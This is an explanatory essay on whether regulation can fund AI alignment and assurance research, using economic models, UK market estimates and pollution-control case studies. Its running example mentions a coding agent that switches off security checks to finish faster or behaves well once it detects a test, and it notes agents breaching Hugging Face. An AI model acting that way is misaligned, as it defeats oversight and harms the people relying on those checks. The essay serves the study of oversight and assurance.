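# Can regulation create paying customers for AI alignment and verification research?

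## Who pays for research that shows whether AI systems are safe?

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers intend. Alignment researchers study how to build aligned systems and how to find out whether a given system is aligned. People outside the company that built a system also want to know, since a failure could hurt them, and they would rather not rely on the developer's claims. Assurance is the evidence and argument that lets someone other than the developer judge whether a system is safe.

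Governments can push developers to produce assurance through mandates and liability. A mandate is a legal requirement to do, show or buy something as a condition of operating. It might require an audit by an outsider. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the company follows the law and its own published rules. In an adequacy assessment, the auditor judges whether those rules and safeguards reduce the risk enough, which is much harder. A mandate might also require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under liability, a court makes the company pay after its system causes harm.

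All of this costs developers money, and some of the money could reach people who study alignment. They have few paying customers today.

### Three different products

Suppose a company wants to know whether its coding agent will ever switch off a security check to finish a task faster. The obvious thing to buy is a behavioural test, in which testers give the agent 1,000 tasks that it could finish faster by switching off a check, and count the failures. If they see none, and the trials are independent, they can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails in fewer than about 0.3% of such cases (the bound is the failure rate p that solves (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05). An agent that handles a million such tasks a day could still fail about 3,000 times a day. The bound holds only for situations like the tested ones. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new nonprofit whose founders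 come from cryptography and other fields, calls testing crucial for finding failures but holds that tests "cannot establish that important classes of problems are absent".

The company could instead pay for better ways of getting evidence. Assurance-oriented alignment research develops these methods, such as tools that examine a model's internal computations for signs of an unintended goal, or techniques for telling whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Such methods make every later test or audit more valuable.

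Deep alignment research is work on why a system has the goals it has and how to guarantee them. RESI's programme is of this kind. Its researchers want precise definitions of safety objectives, mechanisms with guarantees that can be analysed before deployment, and impossibility results. Deep and assurance-oriented research overlap, since an auditor could also use a good theory of how training forms goals to decide where to look. But buying such research is very different from buying a test, which covers one product and takes a contractor as little as a few weeks.

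### Why so few buyers

Take some invented numbers. A failure would do $1 billion of harm. The developer would bear a tenth of that in repairs and lost business, and strangers would bear the rest. A $5 million research project would cut the chance of the failure by one percentage point. To society the project is worth $10 million, so somebody ought to pay for it. To the developer it is worth $1 million, so the developer won't. In general, a developer that thinks only of profit will pay when

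s × Δp × H > C

where H is the harm, Δp the cut in its probability, s the share of the harm that falls on the developer, and C the cost of the research. Liability raises s. A mandate bypasses the calculation, because the developer has to pay in order to operate.

Customers could in principle push developers to pay for safety research by refusing to buy from those with poor evidence, but they have trouble telling strong evidence from weak. Suppose one firm offers to assess a model with a checklist in a week, and another offers three months of experiments. If both reports are reassuring, a buyer without specialist staff cannot tell what the more expensive assessment added, so the checklist wins because it is cheaper.

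If a developer pays for a new way to detect hidden goals and publishes it, competitors will use it for free. Keeping the method secret destroys much of its value as assurance, because outsiders have little reason to trust evidence from a method that nobody else has examined. Deep research may also produce results that developers have no commercial need for, such as a proof that nobody can guarantee the safety of their products.

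*Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, by the consultancy Frontier Economics, reaches a similar diagnosis. It identifies the barriers as information asymmetries, positive externalities (benefits to people who do not pay), uncertainty about the AI market, and coordination failure. Frontier did the work for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which combined it with a survey of 1,347 business leaders, 30 interviews and some focus groups. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) attributes low demand mainly to potential buyers knowing little about the risks, the rules or what assurance could do for them. Quality is also hard to judge. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum review in which more than 38% of the AI governance tools examined mentioned, recommended or used problematic metrics. Outside assessors also need access to the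 models, and developers control that access.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, is more hopeful about voluntary demand. According to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, the institute argues that companies may adopt assurance to protect their reputations and to signal to investors that they have reduced the risk of expensive failures. DSIT found that most current users do buy assurance to limit reputational risk. But members of the public in DSIT's focus groups judged trustworthiness by shortcuts such as brand familiarity, word of mouth and certification marks, so a company can satisfy such customers with a certification mark, however weak the assurance behind it.

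Demand seems stronger where the buyer would suffer from the failure. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, drew on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers and found that the drivers of demand there include the risk of high-consequence errors, policy requirements and the need to check vendors' claims. Police forces, for instance, outsourced accuracy and bias tests of live facial recognition. Even in this sector, buyers struggle with confusing offers, slow procurement and a culture in which, as one official put it, assurance looks like "standing still and thinking about the problem". The police tests also measure behaviour, and a force that needs to know its error rate has no particular reason to pay for a theory of how models acquire goals.

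### Who pays now

Developers are probably the largest funders, mostly through their own staff and computing power. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company invests heavily in alignment and safety research. Developers give much less to outside researchers. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, an international grant programme. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers grants of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, one of the company's own products.

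Philanthropy supplies the large sums for independent research. In 2026 the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls this its largest AI safety grant ever. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* lists $108 million as the base and another $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder at the start. Resolution wants to bring rigorous alignment research closer to an even footing with the frontier labs, which suggests that even $160 million leaves it behind them. It says it aims to achieve higher-confidence alignment or, failing that, to produce evidence of why alignment is hard.

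Other nonprofits are funded the same way. FAR.AI, a research group, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, and its principal supporters include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). OpenAI has also relied on a foundation-funded group for an independent investigation. After its agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it brought in two outside groups to investigate, one of which was Redwood Research. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

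Governments spend less. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, which made its first 60 awards with total funding of £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Some of that money is private. OpenAI's contribution is part of the same programme, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, joined when the coalition planned to direct up to $20 million, so adding up the separate announcements would count some money twice. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency also runs Safeguarded AI, a programme on formal safety guarantees. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024) puts its funding at £59 million. The UK government promised a further £11 million for new assurance methods in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), on the grounds that market incentives for such investment are weak.

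Most of the outside money is therefore donated. Donors can stop giving, and many of them hold wealth that rises and falls with the companies under study. Stan reports a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if both Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since listed. Chen wants funders to estimate the chance that frontier AI companies lose, say, 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and suspects that major donors are heavily exposed to AI. One commenter replied that this may not matter much, since funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. That may be right, but share prices could fall without the technology stalling, and the research would then be just as necessary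 but have much less funding.

### Britain's billion-pound assurance market

The official figures for the UK's AI assurance industry look very large next to these grants. DSIT reported 524 firms in 2024, with an estimated 12,572 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added (the value of what firms produce minus the cost of what they buy in). Frontier Economics made the estimate. Its government contract for AI assurance work was worth £159,725 and ran for just under four months, according to the procurement site Contracts Finder (2023).

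Only 84 of the 524 firms specialise in assurance, and they account for about £0.36 billion of the total. The largest group of suppliers is AI developers, with 225 firms. Another 182 are diversified firms, and 33 do assurance in-house. In its roadmap, the government repeats the figure of 524 but also mentions 161 UK-based assurance firms, without reconciling the two numbers.

Frontier Economics then extended the growth of the previous five years, roughly 18% a year, and projected that the market would reach £6.53 billion by 2035 even if many of the present barriers remained. A year later, the government's figure for 2035 was £18.8 billion, which would require growth of about 30% a year. The roadmap contains no calculation for this figure, but makes it conditional on Britain overcoming the barriers to widespread AI adoption. In the roadmap the market could reach "over" £18.8 billion, while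 in a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament it could be worth "as much as" that. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put the country's entire AI sector at £11.8 billion in 2024. The sector had doubled in a year, so £18.8 billion is not absurd. But meeting the roadmap's condition would mean that British organisations use more AI, which doesn't imply that anyone would examine the systems more closely.

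Alignment is probably a small share of this market, though neither DSIT nor the roadmap gives a figure. Suppliers mainly sell technical tools for assessing systems, along with advice, training and procedures. The specialised firms' key customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. In DSIT's survey, 98% of business leaders knew of risk assessments, but only 35% knew of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. DSIT also excluded nonprofits and universities from its count because they do not provide commercial services. Organisations like Redwood and Resolution are nonprofits or depend on grants, so a British equivalent could double in size without changing the £1.01 billion figure.

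### The $276 billion forecast

In July 2024, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways reported a much larger figure in a paper for the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank. They wrote that the global market for "AI assurance technologies" could reach $276 billion by 2030. The estimate came from modelling by Juniper Ventures, an investment firm that, according to its backer DNV, invests only in AI assurance and so has a financial interest in the size of the market. Karner and colleagues repeated the figure in January 2026, alongside the £18.8 billion, without testing either.

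Juniper's model starts from $1.6 billion in 2023, so the market would have to grow more than 170-fold in seven years, slightly more than doubling every year. At a steady growth rate, it would pass $30 billion in 2027. Gartner (2026), a market research company, forecasts that the market for securing AI will be $4.8 billion in 2027 and $7.7 billion in 2028. Dell'Oro, another research company, expects nearly $8 billion for AI systems security in 2030, according to ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030*. These forecasts cover narrower categories, so they don't refute Juniper's by themselves. But security is one of the five areas in Juniper's $276 billion, and if it comes to around $8 billion, the other four have to make up the remaining $268 billion. The same article puts all enterprise spending on AI at up to $400 billion in 2030, and assurance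 would have to equal more than two thirds of that.

The market estimate depends heavily on a broad definition. Besides alignment and security, the definition includes auditing tools, risk management software, digital authentication, tamper-proof enclosures for chips, watermarks and moderation of AI-generated content. Many of these products did not yet exist at scale. The $24 billion a year that Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways suggest for British firms also assumes that the UK would win the same share of this market (about 8.5%) as it has of cybersecurity.

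They give no separate sum for alignment and say industry has historically neglected its techniques. They call present demand weak and do not expect the market to develop without help, so they ask the government for prizes, seed grants and mandatory standards. They argue that having to comply would make firms buy assurance, much as emissions standards drove investment in climate technology.

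## How can a legal requirement create customers for safety research?

Suppose a law forbids a company to release a coding agent until it has shown that the agent won't switch off security checks to save time. Somebody has to set the standard of proof, meaning how much evidence is enough. A regulator, auditor or other judge has to examine what the company submits, and the company has to face a penalty if the evidence falls short. The company then has a reason to buy evidence. If enough companies keep buying, a supplier may spend its own money on better ways of producing it. Researchers get money only when companies buy evidence or suppliers invest in better methods, so all the earlier steps have to work first.

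*Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation* (Ashford, Ayers and Stone, 1985) describes a shorter version of this chain for American environmental, health and safety rules, in which a rule prompts a firm to respond and the response leads to a technology. The responding firm can be a pollution-control specialist or a newcomer from another industry, not only the firm under the rule. In AI, the research could come from the developer's own staff, an outside assessor, or a university group that has never had an AI company as a customer.

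### Where the chain can break

The duty may fall on the wrong companies, or on companies that can avoid it. If a law covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, a developer just above the threshold can escape it by training with slightly less. ITIF's *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States* (2011), a literature review from an American think tank, calls this "circumventive innovation" and associates it with rules of narrow scope. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a game-theoretic model of a regulator, a company that develops a general-purpose AI, and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. In the model, weak rules on the specialists alone often make the technology less safe. Suitable standards on both the developer and the specialists can leave both better off than no regulation, because the rules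 commit each to its share of the work. The paper has no data to test the model, but its result is relevant to any law that regulates uses of AI without regulating the developer.

If the standard of proof is low, a developer can meet it with evidence that is easy to produce. For example, a thousand trials without a failure would satisfy a rule that the agent must fail in fewer than 1% of cases. Those trials would reveal little about an agent that behaves well because it has detected the test, and the developer would have no legal reason to pay for research on that problem. A high standard also does little good if whoever judges the evidence has no access to the model or can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. A regulator without specialist staff would have as much trouble judging the evidence as a private buyer.

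Even when a developer buys, one sale may only pay for labour. To invest in a new method, a supplier has to expect lasting demand. *Environmental policy and innovation* (Popp, 2019) describes a survey of 390 German energy companies, which found that both the credibility and consistency of policy mattered for green innovation. A supplier can also invest in the wrong invention. After American regulators restricted lead in petrol, someone developed a trap that caught the lead in the exhaust. According to Ashford and colleagues, the trap worked but let through too much lead for the catalytic converters that carmakers were adopting, so nobody could use it.

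Companies can also start research early because they expect a rule. Monsanto, the only American maker of PCBs (toxic chemicals used in electrical equipment), restricted its sales in 1970. In 1976, three years before the ban on manufacture, it announced that it would close its plant. Other firms were already looking for substitutes. But Ashford and colleagues call a government's first show of concern an unreliable stimulus, because political pressure can change what the final rule requires.

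### The cheapest way to pass

The penalty matters so much because a developer can usually choose between real evidence and something that looks like it. Say it can pay $1 million for paperwork, such as a polished report on tests it has already run, or $20 million for research that settles whether the agent is safe. The paperwork saves $19 million. If p is the chance that the judge sees through it, and L is what the company then loses, the company buys the research only if

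p × L > $19 million

A $3 million fine can never achieve this. Even if the judge catches every empty report, the company loses only $3 million each time, so paying the fine is always cheaper than doing the research. Suppose the judge can instead delay the release, and the delay would cost the company $500 million in lost profit. Research then becomes the cheaper choice once p exceeds 19/500, or 3.8%.

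These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the company cares only about expected profit, knows p, and makes the choice once. It also assumes that research always satisfies the judge and has no commercial value of its own. L includes all the consequences of being caught, such as the cost of redoing the work.

The most doubtful assumption is that a company that does the research always passes, since the research can find that the agent is unsafe. Suppose there is a 10% chance of this, and that it leads to the same $500 million delay. The expected cost of research is then $70 million, and the company prefers paperwork unless the judge catches the paperwork more than 13.8% of the time. The more likely a company thinks it is that research will find a problem, the stronger its incentive to avoid doing the research.

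Suppose the company can also buy something in between, a $5 million behavioural test, and the judge rejects paperwork 10% of the time, the test 1% of the time and research never. With the $500 million delay, and leaving out the chance of bad news, the expected cost is $51 million for paperwork, $10 million for the test and $20 million for research. The company buys the test, and would buy the research only if the judge rejected the test more than 3% of the time. A judge who is good at spotting empty reports but takes behavioural tests at face value therefore creates a market for behavioural tests.

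Lost business can add to the legal penalty. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that public audits encourage companies to reduce risks because failing one can damage their reputation. If a $3 million fine came with $200 million in lost contracts, the company would choose research over paperwork once the chance of detection exceeded about 9.4%. This depends on customers reading the audit results and caring about them.

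A supplier can also change this calculation by lowering the price of research. If an invention cut the price of the same research from $20 million to $3 million, the $500 million delay would work if the judge caught more than 0.4% of empty reports, and even the $3 million fine would work if the judge caught more than two thirds of them. How much a supplier could earn from such an invention depends on what the law lets it sell.

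### Procedures, results and technology-forcing rules

A law can prescribe a procedure, for example by requiring every developer to run a named set of tests and publish the scores. Suppliers then compete to run those tests cheaply. Someone who invents a better test has no customers until the government amends the rule. Ashford and colleagues observe that detailed specifications may discourage innovation but spread the best existing technology quickly. That quick spread could be valuable in AI if some developers already test well and others hardly test at all.

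The law can instead set a required result and leave the method open. Suppose the agent must switch off security checks in fewer than one in a million tasks. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, a developer would need about three million independent trials without a failure, so it would pay for a method that needed fewer. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec et al., 2013) reports evidence that such performance standards lead to more innovation than rules that specify the technology. It also cites a review which found that firms have no incentive to do better than the standard. A developer that meets the one-in-a-million limit gains nothing under the rule by reaching one in ten million. Pollution taxes avoid this problem because a firm saves money on every further tonne it doesn't emit. A tax on AI risk would need an agreed measure of that risk, and developing one is among the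 aims of the research.

Rules about results can turn into rules about methods. Jaffe and Palmer, in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997), noted that American emission standards rarely required a particular device. But regulators often based the limit on what a particular device could achieve, and firms that installed that device got permits more easily. If an AI regulator published one example of acceptable evidence, cautious developers would probably copy it.

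A technology-forcing rule sets a target that existing technology cannot meet. It gives suppliers the strongest reason to invent, because they cannot sell a way to comply until someone has invented one. Ashford and colleagues reviewed ten American regulations and concluded that stringency was the most important influence on innovation. The bans on mercury and lead in paint were very strict, but manufacturers already had substitutes and switched to them. PCBs were harder to replace. Monsanto left the market, Dow Corning and General Electric independently developed a silicone fluid for transformers, and other firms found four substitutes for capacitors. When regulators banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from aerosol cans, firms outside the chemical industry developed a pump that needed no propellant and cost less. The inventors were often newcomers. The review is a set of case histories, and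 Ashford and colleagues acknowledge that their account is "somewhat subjective and impressionistic".

Alignment differs from these cases in a way that seems important. A chemist can check whether a transformer contains PCBs, but no comparable test shows whether an AI system is aligned. A technology-forcing rule for alignment would therefore also have to force the invention of such a test. Until then, the judge could not tell whether a developer had met the target.

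### Few buyers, easy copying and soft targets

The market for a new method may be tiny because there are few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Suppose a method costs $30 million to develop and the supplier earns $3 million on each sale. If the law covers five developers and each buys once, the supplier loses $15 million. It breaks even if they all buy twice, or if similar laws abroad bring in five more customers who each buy once. With only five buyers, each can also push for a lower price after the supplier has paid for development, or build the method itself.

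Foreign demand can make a large difference. Popp cites a study of wind power patents in which a country's own policies had 12 times the marginal effect of policies abroad, but the foreign market was so much larger that its overall effect was about twice as great. An alignment laboratory would have far fewer potential customers than wind turbine makers do, even if every government passed the same law.

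A mandate doesn't stop others from copying a safety method. *Regulation and Innovation*, published by the Yale Journal on Regulation, distinguishes failures of demand, which regulation can address, from failures in which free riders keep innovators from earning a return. Patents help with free riding, but a patent on a way of interpreting a model's internal computations might be hard to enforce against a company that uses the method in private. If the inventor kept the method secret instead, the evidence it produced would be less convincing.

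A mandate may still help when developers copy from each other. Ambec and colleagues describe a model in which firms invest too little in research because their competitors capture part of the return. A rule that forces all of them to adopt new technology can raise research across the industry. This does little for an independent supplier whose first customer can learn the method and do without the supplier next time. Grants and prizes could fund the invention, and the mandate would then make developers pay for its use.

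Finally, developers may not believe the threat. If none of them can meet the target by the deadline, the regulator must either stop every release or relax the rule, and developers may expect it to relax the rule. Suppose they see a one-in-five chance that the regulator will impose the $500 million delay on a company it catches. The expected loss from being caught then falls to $100 million, and the chance of detection has to exceed 19% before research pays.

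Developers may also have a reason to hold back on safety research. Jaffe and Palmer cite a 1978 argument that firms may avoid innovating if they expect regulators to respond by tightening the standard. A developer that proves a demanding safety target is feasible may be required to meet it from then on. An independent supplier has the opposite incentive because tighter rules bring it more business, which is a good reason to want research done outside the developers.

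ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018) advises regulators to set long-term goals where conditions favour innovation, and to be patient but vigilant while firms explore. Ashford and colleagues favour a "fail-soft" approach, in which the regulator is lenient with a firm that made an honest but imperfect attempt, so that trying something new is less risky. In AI, though, the regulator would have to distinguish an honest failure from an expensive-looking effort made for show, which takes the same expertise as judging the evidence.

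### The Porter hypothesis

Economists have spent decades on the more general question of whether regulation makes firms innovate. Much of this work responds to Michael Porter of Harvard Business School, who argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules often make companies more competitive. The obvious objection is that firms would have adopted profitable innovations without a law. Jaffe and Palmer split Porter's claim into three:

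- The narrow version holds that certain types of regulation stimulate innovation, namely those that focus on outcomes and leave the process open.
- The weak version holds that regulation stimulates certain kinds of innovation, possibly at the expense of more profitable work.
- The strong version holds that the innovation more than pays for the cost of compliance.

A government that wants safety research needs only the weak version. The research can be worth having even if developers lose money on it.

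Jaffe and Palmer used data on about two dozen American manufacturing industries from the 1970s to 1991, and estimated

log(R&D)ᵢₜ = β₁ log(value added)ᵢₜ + β₂ log(government R&D)ᵢₜ + β₃ log(compliance cost)ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + αᵢ + μₜ + εᵢₜ

Here i is the industry and t is the year. The term αᵢ captures permanent differences between industries, μₜ captures whatever affected all industries in a given year, and εᵢₜ is the error. The key coefficient, β₃, relates research spending to the previous year's spending on pollution control. It was about 0.15, so a 1% rise in pollution control spending went with a 0.15% rise in research spending the next year, and a doubling would go with a rise of about 11%. Without the αᵢ term the relationship was negative, because high-tech industries tend to spend less on pollution control.

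They ran a similar regression on patents and found no significant effect, even though firms had spent more on research. This may be because the study counted patents of every kind, so new pollution technology could have displaced other inventions. Ambec and colleagues list eight later or parallel studies that counted only environmental patents, and all found a positive link with regulation.

Jaffe and Palmer said that they were not really testing Porter's hypothesis. Compliance cost is a poor measure of strictness, since a firm that responds badly to a mild rule also spends a lot. The effect varied widely by industry, from strongly positive in electronic components to negative in fabricated metals. Their data left out the cost of product rules such as car emission standards. They also pointed out that the supply of researchers is nearly fixed in the short run, so more research in one place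 may mean less in another. That worry applies strongly to alignment, where an audit mandate could draw people away from deep research.

Later reviews mostly support the weak version of the Porter hypothesis. Ambec and colleagues found a positive link between environmental regulation and innovation, though its strength varied. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined 58 papers and also found a positive effect on green innovation. Command-and-control rules, which impose requirements directly instead of putting a price on pollution, were the most consistent and effective in that analysis, although many economists prefer taxes and tradable permits.

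Two studies that Popp reviews give reasons for caution. In one, countries that signed treaties to cut sulphur dioxide saw more innovation just before and during the year of signing, but the increase did not last. He considers this consistent with the idea that a fixed target encourages research only until firms can meet it. In the other, higher oil prices led to more patents on fuel-efficient cars, but fuel economy standards did not.

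The strong version of the Porter hypothesis, that regulation makes firms more competitive, has less empirical support. Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, collected more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications and found that the most likely result was no statistically significant effect. AI developers should therefore not expect mandatory safety research to pay for itself, and they will probably keep looking for the cheapest way to comply.

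Almost all of this evidence comes from pollution. Meyers and de Streel (2026), in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, found very little research on whether the hypothesis applies to digital rules, and they doubt that it carries over easily. They wrote for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, with support or input from Amazon, Microsoft and others. Their main example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Lawmakers hoped it would create a thriving European privacy technology industry, but that did not happen. The GDPR resembles an AI mandate more closely than a ban on PCBs does, since it places broad duties on software companies and compliance is hard to measure. But the lack of a thriving European industry doesn't show that the law failed to create customers, because companies could have bought their privacy tools from California.

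## Did emissions rules create a market for new technology?

Two American cases show much more about who invented what and who paid for it than industry-wide averages do. In 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act, and over the next two decades carmakers and coal-burning power companies had to buy equipment they had resisted. Researchers have since traced the patents, costs and performance of that equipment.

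### The catalytic converter

The 1970 Clean Air Act amendments required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) by 1975 than in 1970, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976 than in 1971. The limits were 3.4 grams per mile for carbon monoxide, 0.41 for hydrocarbons and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides. No carmaker had the technology to meet these limits, and the law did not prescribe one. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) quotes a warning from Lee Iacocca of Ford and other executives that the requirement "could prevent continued production of automobiles".

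Eugene Houdry had already invented the first catalytic converter technology, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*. A converter passes exhaust over a catalyst, which turns carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. But lead in petrol ruined the catalyst, and drivers had little reason to buy a converter because each would have paid the full price for cleaner air that everyone would share.

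California tried to create a market for emissions controls in the 1960s, but the attempt drove many suppliers away. The state began with "technology-following" policies, which required devices only once they existed. Independent companies developed four, but the carmakers used none of them and soon introduced their own controls. Many of the independents then left the field because they thought California's process was too unreliable to justify further investment (Air & Waste Management Association, 2009).

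The federal limits were much harder to meet. Carmakers first tried to comply by modifying their engines. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell conclude that the strict limits, especially the one on nitrogen oxides, eventually forced carmakers to adopt converters. Ford and General Motors pursued different designs. In 1975 Honda and Chrysler brought out engines meant to meet the interim standards without a converter.

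Much of the early invention came from outside the car companies. *Forcing technological change* (Lee, Veloso and colleagues, 2010) combined patents, expert interviews, engineering papers and learning curves, and found that component suppliers were important sources of innovation in the 1970s. The suppliers with the most patents included Engelhard and Corning, which already worked with catalysts and ceramics. Carmakers gradually took the lead.

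Some carmakers took the law more seriously than others. *Regulator credibility* (Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2008) reports that GM and Ford invested heavily in research and equipment. It also summarises a 2005 study by the economists David Gerard and Lester Lave, who suggest that Chrysler may have held back because it did not believe that regulators would enforce the law. Chrysler may instead have bet on a different technology, which would be consistent with its 1975 engine.

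### The fight over the deadline

The law let the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the standards for one year if carmakers could not meet them. To decide, the agency needed its own view of what was technically possible. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the technical assessments and hearings it held between 1972 and 1975. The carmakers knew the most about their own engines, but they had an interest in calling the standards impossible to meet. Outside suppliers could give the agency a second opinion, because those with converters to sell had an interest in showing that the standards could be met.

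William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, granted the extra year but set strict interim limits. Time reported that he angered both sides about equally. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader called the decision "capitulation to the domestic auto industry", and the carmakers objected to the interim limits. In 1977 Congress postponed the full hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the other two to 1981. It also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

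The final targets took effect five or six years late, one of them in a much weaker form, but the interim limits were strict enough to bring catalytic converters to market. Manufacturers introduced a two-way catalyst, for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, in 1975, and a three-way catalyst that also handled nitrogen oxides in 1981, according to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). Emissions kept falling as later rules tightened the limits. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, by Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, finds that new American vehicles now emit over 99% less air pollution per mile than new vehicles did when standards began in 1967.

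The same carmakers faced a second technology-forcing rule in the same years, with a very different result. The federal highway safety agency required that, from July 1973, cars protect front-seat passengers without seat belts they had to fasten, which meant airbags. GM ordered 100,000 airbag sensor systems but sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976, and then stopped offering them. Airbags came back in the late 1980s, when Chrysler made them standard in its domestic cars.

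Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, compare the emissions and airbag rules and describe an explanation by Gerard and Lave. The safety agency could postpone its own deadlines, so carmakers could hope to win delays by pressuring it. The EPA could grant little without an act of Congress, which made its threat more believable. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue more generally that how a government implements such a rule strongly affects whether the technology develops and spreads. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso accept that the agencies differed but think this account pays too little attention to the technologies. Customer demand also mattered, since few people chose airbags when GM offered them as an option.

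### What the car patents show

Lee, Veloso and Hounshell collected 2,098 American patents on car emission controls that companies applied for between 1970 and 1998. They used the cost of the control devices as a measure of how strict the rules were, and let its effect differ between seven periods. In simplified form, they estimated

E(patentsᵢₜ) = exp(Σ_T δ_T × D_T × cost_{t−1} + controls)

Here i is a firm, t is a year, and D_T equals one in period T and zero otherwise. If δ_T is positive, then in period T firms applied for more patents when the rules had become more expensive to meet. The controls include the total number of car patents, in case carmakers were patenting more of everything.

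The effect was positive and significant only in 1970–73 and 1990–93, for both carmakers and suppliers. Each period followed or included a major tightening of the law. Between them, patenting fell below 50 a year and stayed there until the late 1980s. In 1978–81 the coefficient was negative, although the limits were still tightening. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell suggest that the industry had worked out the three-way catalyst by the mid-1970s and that Congress's delay had removed the urgency. This fits the treaty evidence in the last section, where research rose around the signing and then declined.

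The evidence is weaker than the two significant results make it look. It depends on two bursts of activity, so any other cause that operated in those years would produce the same pattern. In their comparison with airbags, the same three researchers estimated a single effect of cost for all of 1968–98 and found no significant link for emissions patents. They attribute this to the quiet 1980s lowering the average, which is plausible, but it means the link's significance depends on how the years are divided.

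Safety patents, including those for airbags, did show a significant link to regulation, even though carmakers had stopped selling airbags for more than a decade. A rule can evidently stimulate invention long before it produces steady customers, and a supplier that depends on sales might go out of business in the meantime.

### Scrubbers

A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide from a power plant's exhaust by bringing the gas into contact with a material such as limestone. Power stations in London used scrubbers as early as 1926. American power plants had only three commercial scrubbers in 1971, although the federal government had funded research since 1955.

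In *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) studied what happened next using patents, research budgets, conference papers, operating records and expert interviews. Inventors applied for at most four relevant American patents a year before 1970 and at least 76 a year afterwards. The number of American scrubber vendors rose from one to 16 during the 1970s.

The study compares how well regulation and public research spending explain the patents. In a broad set of 2,681 patents, the timing of new laws explained 39% of the year-to-year variation, and public research spending explained 4%. In a more carefully selected set of 1,237 patents, the timing of laws explained 64%, and research spending again explained almost nothing. These percentages depend on the researchers' judgement about which years inventors were likely to be responding to a law, so the jump around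 1970 is more convincing evidence.

Public money may have produced few patents, as the 4% indicates, but it helped to show that the required technology worked, which made the rule easier to defend. Power companies argued in court that nobody had adequately demonstrated scrubbers, so the EPA paid for three prototypes at a working power station in 1972 and sharply increased its research budget in the mid-1970s. Taylor and colleagues call the test site key to the technology now in use around the world. Hart and Kallas report that many observers consider the EPA's programme a success.

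The strictness of the rules also changed which technologies people worked on. In the early 1970s a power company could comply by burning low-sulphur coal or by cleaning coal before burning it, and patents on coal cleaning grew quickly. Commercial cleaning removed less than 30% of the sulphur. In 1979 the EPA required new plants to cut their potential emissions by 70–90%, and patenting on coal cleaning collapsed. Work on a cheap but limited kind of evidence about AI systems could collapse in a similar way if a regulator stopped accepting it.

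Scrubbers got much cheaper with use. Taylor and colleagues examined records from 88 plants and found that each time the total electricity generated with scrubbers doubled, operating costs fell to 83% of their previous level. Three doublings would bring them down to 57% of where they started (0.83³). The capital cost of a standard system halved over about 20 years. Early scrubbers clogged so badly that workers sometimes had to clear them with jackhammers or dynamite. Vendors and operators could gain the experience that lowered costs only because plants had bought these unreliable machines.

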